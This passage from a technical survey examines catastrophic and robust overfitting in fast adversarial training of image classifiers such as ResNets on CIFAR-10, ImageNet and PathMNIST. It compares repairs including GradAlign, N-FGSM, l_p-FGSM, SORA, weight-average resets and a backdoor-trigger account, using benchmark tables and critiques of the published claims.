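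They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 for every ε from 1/255 to 16/255. Up to 6/255, all the methods were about equally robust. The differences appeared at larger budgets:

| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
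| Free, m = 8 | 77.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

Free training and even two-step PGD can also collapse, although at larger budgets than FGSM. The 9.9% for two-step PGD is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. GradAlign prevented the collapse in every setting, including ε = 32/255, where the perturbations were so large that clean accuracy was only 23%.

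GradAlign is harder to justify at the standard perturbation size of 8/255, where two-step PGD training was at least as robust and, judging by the number of passes, takes only about 1.5 times as long as FGSM training. The PGD accuracies come from 1,000 test images, so each has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and gaps of about a point may be due to chance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also chose λ using test-set results, though at 16/255 values from 0.25 to 4 worked nearly as well.

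Tests with AutoAttack confirmed that GradAlign's robustness was largely real. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 44.5% for the GradAlign networks and 42.8% for the random-start networks. At 16/255, however, the GradAlign networks' accuracy fell from 28.9% under PGD to 20.6% under AutoAttack, so PGD had considerably overestimated their robustness.

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar fix in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*. They found that the curvature of the loss along the FGSM direction surged just as accuracy under PGD dropped. Their penalty is the length of the difference between the gradients at x and at the FGSM point, so it also counts changes in the gradient's size. If the two gradients are (3, −4) and (6, −8), this penalty is 5, while GradAlign's is zero. Training a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs with this penalty took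 106 minutes, about half the 214 minutes for 20-step PGD training.

GradAlign seems to benefit from ignoring gradient length, at least at large perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion separately tested FGSM training with an older curvature penalty, much like the one Huang and colleagues used, and with a penalty on the squared gradient length. At a budget of 8/255, both penalties prevented the collapse and came within a percentage point of GradAlign. At 16/255, the curvature penalty gave 25.4% accuracy under PGD, and the length penalty gave 13.6%, with large differences between runs.

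### Failures partway along the step

Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) found that a collapsed network can withstand the full FGSM perturbation and still fail against a smaller one in the same direction. They called this decision boundary distortion. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports the same pattern in a network trained with plain FGSM.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss after taking a fraction s of the FGSM step is 0.2 + 2.4s − 2.3s². As in the earlier one-input example, a loss above 0.693 means a wrong answer.

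| Fraction of the step | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The gradient at the image points in a direction that raises the loss, but the full step overshoots to a point where the loss is low again. Training only at s = 1 doesn't correct the misclassifications between the image and that point. PGD finds them because it takes smaller steps, which agrees with Wong and colleagues' observation that PGD perturbations of collapsed networks lie inside the ball. Random starts may not remove the problem, since *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) argues that random-start FGSM with large steps can also lower the loss near the edge of the ball while raising it inside.

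Kim and colleagues address this by checking intermediate step sizes during training and choosing a suitable one for each image. In the example, a check at s = 0.5 would find an adversarial example that the full step misses. Each check needs only a forward pass, because the direction stays the same. "Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization" reports that this method keeps working at larger training budgets, where FGSM and random-start FGSM collapse, but that it produces less robust networks than the method proposed in that paper.

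The distortion may be a cause of the collapse or only a sign of it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) says Kim and colleagues hypothesized that it is the cause, whereas the 2022 paper on local linearization describes it as a result. The 2021 paper also describes another group's more direct fix, which switches to multi-step PGD as soon as a collapse is detected and returns to FGSM once the network has recovered. This works, but it adds computation and doesn't explain why a few PGD steps restore robustness.

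### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training also overfits, but more gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout training. Accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, then declined to 48.6% by the end, although the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. They also found it under l_2 budgets and on other datasets, including ImageNet, where accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

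Robust overfitting is closer to the usual meaning of overfitting. The network remains robust on its training images but gradually loses robustness on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, it loses robustness to PGD on both within an epoch or two. The FGSM attack also becomes useless in catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting occurs even when a multi-step attack generates the training examples. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting in FGSM training as well, so a single training method can have both problems.

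The usual remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means using the network saved at its best epoch. With early stopping, plain PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% published for TRADES, a newer method that balances clean and robust errors. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent improvements on PGD training. Their best figures are slightly optimistic because they chose the epoch by its result on the test images. They also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but only extra unlabelled data improved on early stopping, and only at certain epochs.

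GradAlign helps separate the two problems. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with it for up to 200 epochs and saw no catastrophic overfitting, but accuracy under PGD still declined slightly as training went on.

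## 2021 to 2026: explanations of the collapse and the repairs they suggest

By the end of 2020, researchers could delay catastrophic overfitting with random starts and prevent it with GradAlign. But GradAlign was slow, and nobody had explained why a network that had grown more robust for twenty epochs could lose its robustness in one. Later work offers rival explanations based on the shape of the loss around each image, how the gradient is spread over the pixels, the movement of the weights, or the information about the label that a perturbation carries. Each explanation comes with a repair, and its supporters usually cite the repair's success as evidence. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because repairs based on different explanations all work in some settings.

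### Repairs from 2021 to 2024

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, is random-start FGSM with larger noise and no clipping. If the noise in each pixel is uniform between −2ε and +2ε, and the sign of the following step of size ε does not depend on it, the average squared change per pixel is 4ε²/3 + ε². The typical change is therefore about 1.53ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had attributed the benefit of a random start to shorter perturbations, but N-FGSM collapses less readily than plain FGSM despite its longer perturbations, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

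Golgooni and colleagues had tried a different change in 2021. FGSM changes a pixel by the full ε even where the gradient is so close to zero that its sign could easily flip. Their method, ZeroGrad, sets the smallest gradient entries to zero before taking the sign, which leaves those pixels unchanged.

Like GradAlign, ELLE (2024) tries to keep the loss nearly linear, but it avoids differentiating twice. It picks two points in the ball and a third on the line between them, then penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the first two. In the results that *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) compares, ELLE's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across runs, so some runs probably still collapsed.

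Another repair targets abnormal adversarial examples, which are perturbed images with a lower loss than the originals, even though the attack is meant to raise the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which training on these examples further distorts the decision boundary, and the distorted boundary produces more of them. A regulariser that suppresses them can prevent the collapse. Lin's later work focuses on the network's layers and attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let the network resist the training attack without becoming robust. It proposes disrupting these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training.

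In 2022, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues showed that the data can trigger the collapse. When they added faint patterns that identified the class to the training images, one-step training collapsed at much smaller perturbation budgets. The patterns helped the network classify images but could not make it robust on their own, which suggests that the collapse begins when the network finds an easy but fragile way to tell the classes apart.

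### Concentrated gradients and the choice of norm

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, proposed to prevent the collapse by changing only the norm of the training perturbation, without noise or a penalty. They first observed that one-step training on CIFAR-10 collapsed with a max-norm budget of 8/255 but not with an l_2 budget of 32/255. However, this comparison also changes the perturbation's size, since a corner of that max-norm ball is 14 times as far from the image in l_2 distance as the l_2 budget allows.

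They then trained with l_p-FGSM at values of p between these extremes, always with ε = 8/255. With p of 32 or more, networks on CIFAR-10 became more robust at first and then collapsed. Lower values prevented the collapse but gave less protection against max-norm attacks. The best values were around 16 to 32. No single p suited every dataset, because SVHN tolerated higher values and CIFAR-100 was more sensitive.

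To choose p during training, Mehouachi and Jabari measured how concentrated the input gradient g is. They adapted the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how many sites an electron's wave function occupies:

PR = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)².

If k of the d entries have equal size and the rest are zero, PR is k. PR therefore measures how many pixels matter, on a scale from 1 to d.

The ratio also gives the angle between the l_2 and max-norm steps. The l_2 step points along g and the max-norm step along sign(g), whose length is √d if no entry is zero. Their inner product is ‖g‖₁, so the cosine of the angle θ between them is

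cos θ = ‖g‖₁/(‖g‖₂√d) = √(PR/d).

For the four-pixel gradient (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), PR is 1.06 and the angle is 59 degrees. FGSM moves all four pixels equally, although nearly all the predicted rise in loss comes from the first. With p = 4, the other three move about a fifth as far as the first, and the angle falls to 19 degrees.

In this account, collapse occurs when gradients this concentrated are combined with a max-norm limit. The FGSM step then points in a different direction from the gradient, and a multi-step attack can exploit the difference. Mehouachi and Jabari found that PR dropped sharply as the collapse began. The timing fits their account, but the drop could equally be a result of the collapse.

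Their rule for choosing p takes four steps:

1. Compute each entry's share of the gradient, ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁.
2. Compute the entropy H = −Σρᵢ log ρᵢ and the average H_m = −(1/d)Σ log ρᵢ. The difference ΔH = H_m − H is the entropy gap.
3. For large p, where q is close to 1, approximate the cosine between the l_2 and l_p steps by √(PR/d) · (1 + (q − 1)ΔH).
4. Choose a target cosine τ and solve for q, which gives q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR) − 1)/ΔH. Then p = q/(q − 1).

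In their experiments, they set τ = cos((1 − β)θ), so the new step must reduce the angle by a fraction β. They used β = 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and β = 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table shows the rule's results at β = 0.1 for gradients whose entries follow three standard distributions, from least to most concentrated.

| Distribution of the gradient entries | PR/d | Angle θ | Entropy gap | Resulting p |
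|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 37° | 0.69 | 16 |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 0.50 | 45° | 1.00 | 14 |
| Log-normal sizes, log-variance 2 | 0.14 | 68° | 2.00 | 8 |

As intended, the rule lowers p as the gradient becomes more concentrated, but only slowly. In the table, the entropy gap rises with concentration, whereas Mehouachi and Jabari wrote that it falls, and their training curves show it falling at the collapse. H_m depends heavily on the smallest gradient entries, so these may have grown relative to the average while the largest came to dominate.

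They also suggested a simpler target, τ = (1 + α)cos θ. The participation ratio then cancels, leaving q = 1 + α/ΔH. In the three cases above, this would make p rise with concentration, the opposite of what they intended.

The theory also requires that lowering p bring the step closer to the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari state this as a lemma, but their proof derives one of its inequalities in the wrong direction. The lemma is still true and has a short proof. The function K(s) = log Σ|gᵢ|ˢ is convex in s. The derivative with respect to q of the log cosine between the l_2 and l_p steps is K′(q) − K′(2q − 2). Because K is convex, this derivative is non-negative whenever q ≥ 2q − 2, which holds for every p ≥ 2. At q = 1 it equals the entropy gap.

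According to a second lemma, weak noise added to the gradient raises ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ on average. This cannot hold in general, because a gradient whose entries all have the same magnitude already has the largest possible ratio, so noise cannot raise it. The claim is plausible for gradients with many entries near zero, since noise enlarges those entries. In that case, the lemma could be linked to the success of random starts, although these add noise to the image rather than to its gradient.

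Mehouachi and Jabari trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 15 epochs, starting from weights pre-trained on ordinary images. The table gives its accuracy under 50-step PGD. The other three rows come from de Jorge and colleagues.

| Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| Random-start FGSM | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
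| Adaptive l_p-FGSM | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

Adaptive l_p-FGSM avoided the collapse at 6/255 and had the highest robust accuracy at both 4/255 and 6/255. At 2/255 it was slightly behind both FGSM and N-FGSM, although Mehouachi and Jabari claimed an advantage at every budget. They took the baselines from another paper, so differences in the training set-up may account for part of the two- to three-point gains over N-FGSM. At 6/255, plain FGSM and random-start FGSM ranked in the opposite order from the 2020 ImageNet runs, which supports the suspicion that chance or training details decided that earlier result.

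The main weakness of this account is that lowering p also shortens the perturbation. At a fixed ε, the largest l_2 length of an l_p step is d^(−1/p) times that of the FGSM step. On CIFAR-10 this factor is 0.78 at p = 32 and 0.61 at p = 16. A shorter step had already improved FGSM training without a change of norm. Mehouachi and Jabari compared their method with other published repairs, but not with FGSM steps of the same length, so their results do not establish that the angle matters.

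### Overfitting to one step size

*SORA*, named after its training method, attributes the collapse to the fixed step size. The researchers trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 until it collapsed, then attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes, including negative ones that move against the sign of the gradient. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255, whereas if the loss were linear, accuracy would fall steadily as the step grew. They called this pattern epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to lower the loss only in the narrow regions that the training perturbations reach. In 2020, Kim and colleagues had found similar failures partway along the FGSM step.

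A trainer would like some warning before this happens. *SORA* obtains one from two gradients that one-step training already computes or nearly computes:

1. The attack uses the input gradient g at the starting point.
2. The backward pass for the weight update starts from the loss at the perturbed image. Extending it by one layer, to the pixels, gives the input gradient g′ there.

The cosine between g and g′ is the measure, called PertAlign. Unlike GradAlign's cosine, it needs no additional gradient computation.

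A lemma relates PertAlign to curvature. For a small step αv and a loss with Hessian H,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖₂²/‖g‖₂²,

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to g. The argument is geometric. The new gradient is approximately g + αHv. The part of αHv that lies along g changes only the gradient's length, and the perpendicular part turns the gradient through an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖₂/‖g‖₂. The cosine of a small angle φ is about 1 − φ²/2.

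For example, if g = (3, 4) and αHv = (0.4, −0.3), the change is perpendicular to g. The formula gives 1 − PertAlign = 0.005, and the exact value is 0.00496. If αHv = (0.3, 0.4), the gradient becomes longer without turning, and PertAlign stays at 1. PertAlign therefore does not detect curvature along the gradient. The lemma also assumes a smooth loss. The collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced to a single filter involved ReLUs switching on and off, which a Hessian does not describe.

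In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and under PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's cosine began to fall at the same time.

The same two gradients indicate how far to step. Along p = sign(g), the quadratic approximation of the loss is

L(x + αp) ≈ L(x) + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2)pᵀHp.

If the curvature pᵀHp is negative, the loss peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Since g′ ≈ g + αHp, the curvature is approximately (pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁)/α. Substituting this gives

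α* = α/(1 − r), where r = pᵀg′/‖g‖₁.

When the gradient hasn't changed, r is 1 and the formula sets no limit, so the method takes the longest step allowed. It does the same when r is above 1, because the loss then curves upwards.

The loss of 0.2 + 2.4s − 2.3s² from the previous section shows how this works. Its slope is 2.4 at the image (s = 0) and −2.2 after the full step (s = 1), so r is −0.917 and α* is 1/1.917 = 0.52. At α*, the loss reaches its maximum of 0.83 and the model misclassifies the image, whereas the full step reaches a loss of only 0.30 and causes no error. The correction finds the maximum exactly because this loss is quadratic.

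The full method keeps a running average of r over past batches and uses it for the next batch, on the assumption that neither the weights nor the typical curvature changes much in between. For each batch it does the following:

1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to every value and compute g.
2. Compute the limit α* = α₀/(1 − r), with α₀ = 0.02 and a maximum of 2ε.
3. Move each value along the sign of its gradient by a random amount between 0 and α*.
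4. Clip the image only to the valid pixel range, then update the weights and the average of r.

The step size α* still shrinks as the loss becomes more curved, but it no longer exactly maximizes the quadratic, because the method uses a constant α₀ in place of the actual step. Like N-FGSM, the method does not project perturbations back into the ball, so a training perturbation can reach 3ε.

The best evidence for *SORA* comes from PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, where one-step training collapses more readily than on CIFAR-10. SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and the regulariser for abnormal adversarial examples each reached 1.9%. The baselines used the single best settings from earlier papers. A search over settings for several baselines found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a substantial loss elsewhere.

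Removing parts of the method shows which of them mattered on PathMNIST:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| Without random step sizes | 85.7% | 45.4% |
| With step size clamped | 86.8% | 34.1% |
| Without the adaptive limit | 89.9% | 17.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the adaptive limit, and almost none came from the random step sizes. This fits better with the view that FGSM overshoots on a curved loss than with the view that its steps lack variety. On CIFAR-10, however, α* stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, so adaptation cannot explain why training did not collapse there. A fixed step size is also not enough to cause the collapse, since PGD training that used only corners of the ball had remained stable.

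### A drift in the weights

These explanations all concern the attack or the loss around an image. Pan instead tracked the weights during training. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved two versions of the network every 100 batches, one with the current weights and one with their exponential moving average. At each update, the average keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes the remaining 0.05% from the current weights.

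The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Between the last healthy checkpoint and the next one, the current weights changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged network kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under PGD throughout. To measure this, Pan had to recompute its batch-normalisation statistics, the stored means and variances that scale its activations, because without that step the network scored no better than chance.

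The weight average resists collapse partly because it changes slowly. Weights from the most recent 100 batches make up only 4.9% of it, and it takes nearly 1,400 batches to make up half. In released training records for other fast methods, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights in 4 of 11 CIFAR-10 runs and did not collapse during training in the other 7. On CIFAR-100, all nine averages with complete enough records eventually collapsed.

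Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their average to their current values and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. Over 12 such paths, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. On the six paths from after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly towards the end. The collapsed networks did not have a lower training loss than the robust ones. Pan concluded that the loss is almost flat along this direction, so gradient noise can move the weights out of the robust region and nothing moves them back.

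The 7.5% figure may make the paths look flatter than they are. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over the classes. With ten classes, the smoothed loss cannot fall below 1.44. If the measured loss includes the smoothing and is 1.9, for example, a 7.5% change is 0.14, nearly a third of the 0.46 that training could still remove.

Finer tracking showed that the collapse builds up in stages. The cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. About 16% of the initially robust validation images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had smaller margins between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score, and images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second training run. After the collapse, accuracy under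 a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so a weak multi-step attack can miss the failure.

The repair is to replace the current weights with their average. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on 1,000 validation images, and it resets the weights if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. It resets at most five times, waiting at least three epochs between resets. Pan chose the threshold from past runs, where accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points in healthy training but dipped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of a collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 let the network recover, but a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, and by then the average was no longer robust enough to help.

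The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the average drifts too and each reset returns the network to a slightly worse position. Without a cap, the program reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs. The version with a cap ended at 38% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than using the average without resets.

Pan therefore applied the reset to a stronger method that computes scores for both the clean and the perturbed image and penalises differences between them. Two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none collapsed with them, but zero failures in four runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. A reset was also triggered in only one of the four runs. One seed that had collapsed without resets survived with them enabled even though none was triggered, so chance must have made the difference there. Better evidence for resetting comes from a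 further test, in which a reset at a fixed epoch, without any detector, also rescued a run that would otherwise have collapsed.

Pan's argument that the average stays robust assumes that the drift has no consistent direction. Pan accepts that plain FGSM training breaks this assumption, yet the detailed measurements of the collapse come from plain FGSM training. Three separate runs also collapsed within three epochs of one another, which would be unlikely if the drift were undirected. A flat training loss can explain why the network does not recover, but the collapse itself needs another cause.

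### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

One candidate for that push is information about the label. A backdoor attack adds a small pattern to some training images so that the network learns to associate it with a class chosen by the attacker. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding patterns to every training image while keeping the correct labels. The network learns to classify images by these patterns instead of their content, so it fails on clean images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of the same effect. In this account, the network learns to infer the label from the FGSM perturbation, much as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had described.

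If the account is right, perturbations for images of the same class should share a pattern. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the FGSM signs for each class and added a loss term that encourages differences between perturbations and their class average. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, random-start FGSM training normally ended with 0% accuracy under 10-step PGD, but with the extra term it ended with 34%.

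This result is hard to interpret. As printed, the term depends on the weights only through the sign of the gradient, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it should have no effect on training. The code presumably uses a smoother version, which may also change the curvature of the loss. That change could prevent the collapse without any trigger.

Other measurements fit the account poorly. After the collapse, the main patterns in the perturbations from different classes overlapped completely, but in a healthy network they were distinct. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that a separate pathway in the network handles perturbations, with the class-wide trigger as a minor component. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. A shared trigger should make them more alike, although the FGSM-trained network's predictions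 within a class were more uniform.

The comparison with backdoors suggested two repairs. The first retrains a collapsed network for one epoch on clean images. This restored stable training for a time, but the collapse tended to return. The second acts on the weights, because collapsed networks had some weights far from the average of their layer. For a layer whose average absolute weight is m, the penalty on a weight w is approximately

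exp(|w − m|/m − 10) · |w − m|.

The exponential factor is 0.007 for a weight 5m from the average, 1 at 10m and 7.4 at 12m, so the penalty has almost no effect on ordinary weights.

The penalty, combined with random-start FGSM at 16/255, kept all three runs stable, with 36% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 16% under AutoAttack. An ordinary squared weight penalty did not prevent the loss of robustness, and clipping the extreme weights prevented it only for a while. GradAlign collapsed in all three runs in the same comparison, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used it successfully at this budget, so the ranking of the repairs seems to depend on training details.

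Zhao and colleagues also tested the outlier penalty on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data, where every class had its own pattern. With patterns of size 6/255, ordinary training gave 10.1% clean accuracy, and adding the penalty raised it to 86.5%. This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism, since the same penalty works on both problems. With patterns of size 8/255, the penalty reached only 46.6%, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues suggested that a network can learn strong patterns without extreme weights.

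In Pan's measurements, restoring the most changed layers of a collapsed network to their healthy values raised its robust accuracy only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% for the healthy network. The harmful change was therefore spread across many layers. Extreme weights may still help start the collapse, but removing them afterwards would probably not be enough to reverse it.

### What the accounts share and how to separate them

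Most of these accounts can be true of the same collapsed network. The flat paths that Pan measured lead to a degenerate minimum of the kind that Tramèr and colleagues had described, where the network has weakened the attack instead of becoming robust. The accounts based on curved losses and concentrated gradients describe the region around an image after the network reaches this minimum, and a trigger would be one way for the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. The added patterns of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are consistent with this picture too, because they give the network an easy feature to exploit.

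Researchers disagree about what starts the collapse. *SORA* and Pan both found that gradients change direction before robust accuracy falls, so the fall in accuracy cannot cause the change in direction, but something else could cause both.

A branching experiment would be more informative. It would start many copies of a network from the same healthy weights, a few hundred batches before a known collapse, and change one property of the training perturbation in each group:

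- One group uses l_p steps and another uses FGSM steps shortened to the same l_2 length. If concentration under the max norm is the cause, only the l_p group should survive. If length matters, both should.
- A third group draws a random step size for each image but keeps the average squared length of FGSM. If overfitting to one step size is the cause, this group should survive.
- A fourth group subtracts the class-wide average from each perturbation and restores its original length. If the network depends on a trigger, this group should survive.
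- A control group continues with plain FGSM and varies only the order of the batches. Undirected drift should scatter the collapses widely in time, and a consistent push should keep them close together.

Each group would need many runs, because chance alone decides the outcome in some of the published experiments.

An experimenter could also test the trigger account without further training, by using a collapsed network to compute FGSM perturbations for images of cats and adding them to images of ships. If the perturbations carry a class-wide trigger, the network should tend to classify the ships as cats. If each perturbation is instead harmless only because of the curvature around its own image, the predictions should not shift consistently towards cats. Repeating the test on checkpoints from before the collapse would show whether the trigger appears early enough to be the cause.

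## One-step and multi-step training compared on robustness, cost and scale

Developers of one-step methods have usually tested them with different networks, schedules and attacks, so their published scores are hard to compare. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained them under a common protocol. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods came within about half a percentage point of the best PGD result in less than half the time. This finding covers only small networks at one budget, and it depends on how the comparison treats weight averaging and collapsed runs.

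### Results under one protocol

Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant of it on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no extra or computer-generated images. They set aside 1,000 training images for validation (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) and kept the version of each network that performed best on them under 10-step PGD. For CIFAR-10, the table gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds.

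| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 ± 0.95% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.66 ± 4.65% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 ± 2.34% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 ± 1.97% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 80.68 ± 0.51% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98 ± 0.91% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |
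| PGD | 85.35 ± 0.14% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 ± 0.32% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |

N-FGSM is about as robust as GradAlign and takes about a third of the time. The fastest method in the benchmark was a version of random-start FGSM with a penalty that keeps the loss from changing abruptly. It reached 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack in 1,824 seconds, about a quarter of the time averaged PGD took.

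Memory can also limit the choice of method. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from the perturbation it stored for the same image in an earlier epoch. It reached 49.89% on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it needed 18.6 GB of GPU memory, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM.

All of these scores are far below the 66.58% scored by an early leader of the RobustBench ranking. Pan and Yao point out that the leading entries use very different architectures and increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of generated images. These entries show how robust a network can become, but they don't isolate the contribution of the training method. Pan and Yao also warn that a very large generated set may blur the boundary between training and test data and so inflate the scores.

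### The choice of PGD baseline

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. LIET scores 5.7 points higher than plain PGD but half a point lower than PGD with weight averaging, which is the fairer baseline because the one-step methods also used averaging. However, according to the protocol, every method used averaging, so the difference between the two PGD results is unexplained.

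The plain PGD score is also unusually low. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports 48.33% for a PGD-trained ResNet-18, and *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2021) reports 48.75% with an earlier version of AutoAttack. The benchmark's PGD network has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than its averaged counterpart, which looks like robust overfitting. Choosing the best checkpoint should have limited that, so the cause is unclear.

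The half-point gap between LIET and averaged PGD is about four standard errors, judging by the variation between runs, so it probably isn't due to random seeds alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is ahead by 0.11 points, only about one standard error.

Tests by You and Lee give some independent support for the one-step methods. FGSM-PGI reached 48.41% in 0.89 hours, compared with 48.33% in 2.34 hours for PGD. But TRADES, a multi-step method that the benchmark does not include, reached 50.16%. One-step training can therefore match standard PGD training on a small network, but this does not make it equal to the best multi-step training.

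### Collapses that the scores hide

Plain FGSM reaches a robust accuracy of 37.28% on the benchmark, although Pan found that it collapsed around epoch 20 under the same protocol. Weight averaging and checkpoint selection preserved an earlier, more robust state of the network. The score is useful to someone who follows both practices, but it is little evidence of whether FGSM training is stable.

Checkpoint selection can also keep a network that has already collapsed. This probably explains the wide spread in ELLE's results, which were 50.74 ± 3.46% under 10-step PGD but 32.46 ± 25.27% under AutoAttack. With three runs, the PGD figures mean that no run scored below about 46%, and the AutoAttack figures fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Validation with 10-step PGD would not have identified the failed run.

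Pan reports a similar case for the method that he later combined with weight resets. In one run without resets, accuracy stayed at 59.2% on the validation images under 10-step PGD but was 7.57% on the test images under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this gap to memorisation of the validation distribution, which is puzzling because the validation images were not used in training. Whatever its cause, the gap is a reason to run a stronger attack before relying on a saved network.

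Someone who can train only once also risks a result well below the average over seeds. Under AutoAttack, the standard deviation across seeds was 5.33 points for random-start FGSM and 0.15 for LIET. Plain FGSM varied little on CIFAR-10 but had a standard deviation of 3.77 points on Tiny-ImageNet, so stability on one dataset does not guarantee stability on another.

### How LIET and NuAT work

LIET is designed to remove information about the correct label from the training perturbations. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that after a collapse, perturbations made for some images could push other images towards the same label. Their experiment is close to the test of the backdoor account proposed in the previous section.

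The method first computes an FGSM perturbation of a plain grey image for each class. Before attacking a training image, it randomly adds or subtracts the perturbation for that image's class, then takes the usual signed gradient step. It also penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images, and smooths the labels unevenly across classes.

The transfer between images was strong at 16/255 but close to chance at 8/255. Label information may therefore explain some collapses at large budgets, but it explains LIET's success in the benchmark less well. The varied starting points or the penalty on changed predictions may matter more there.

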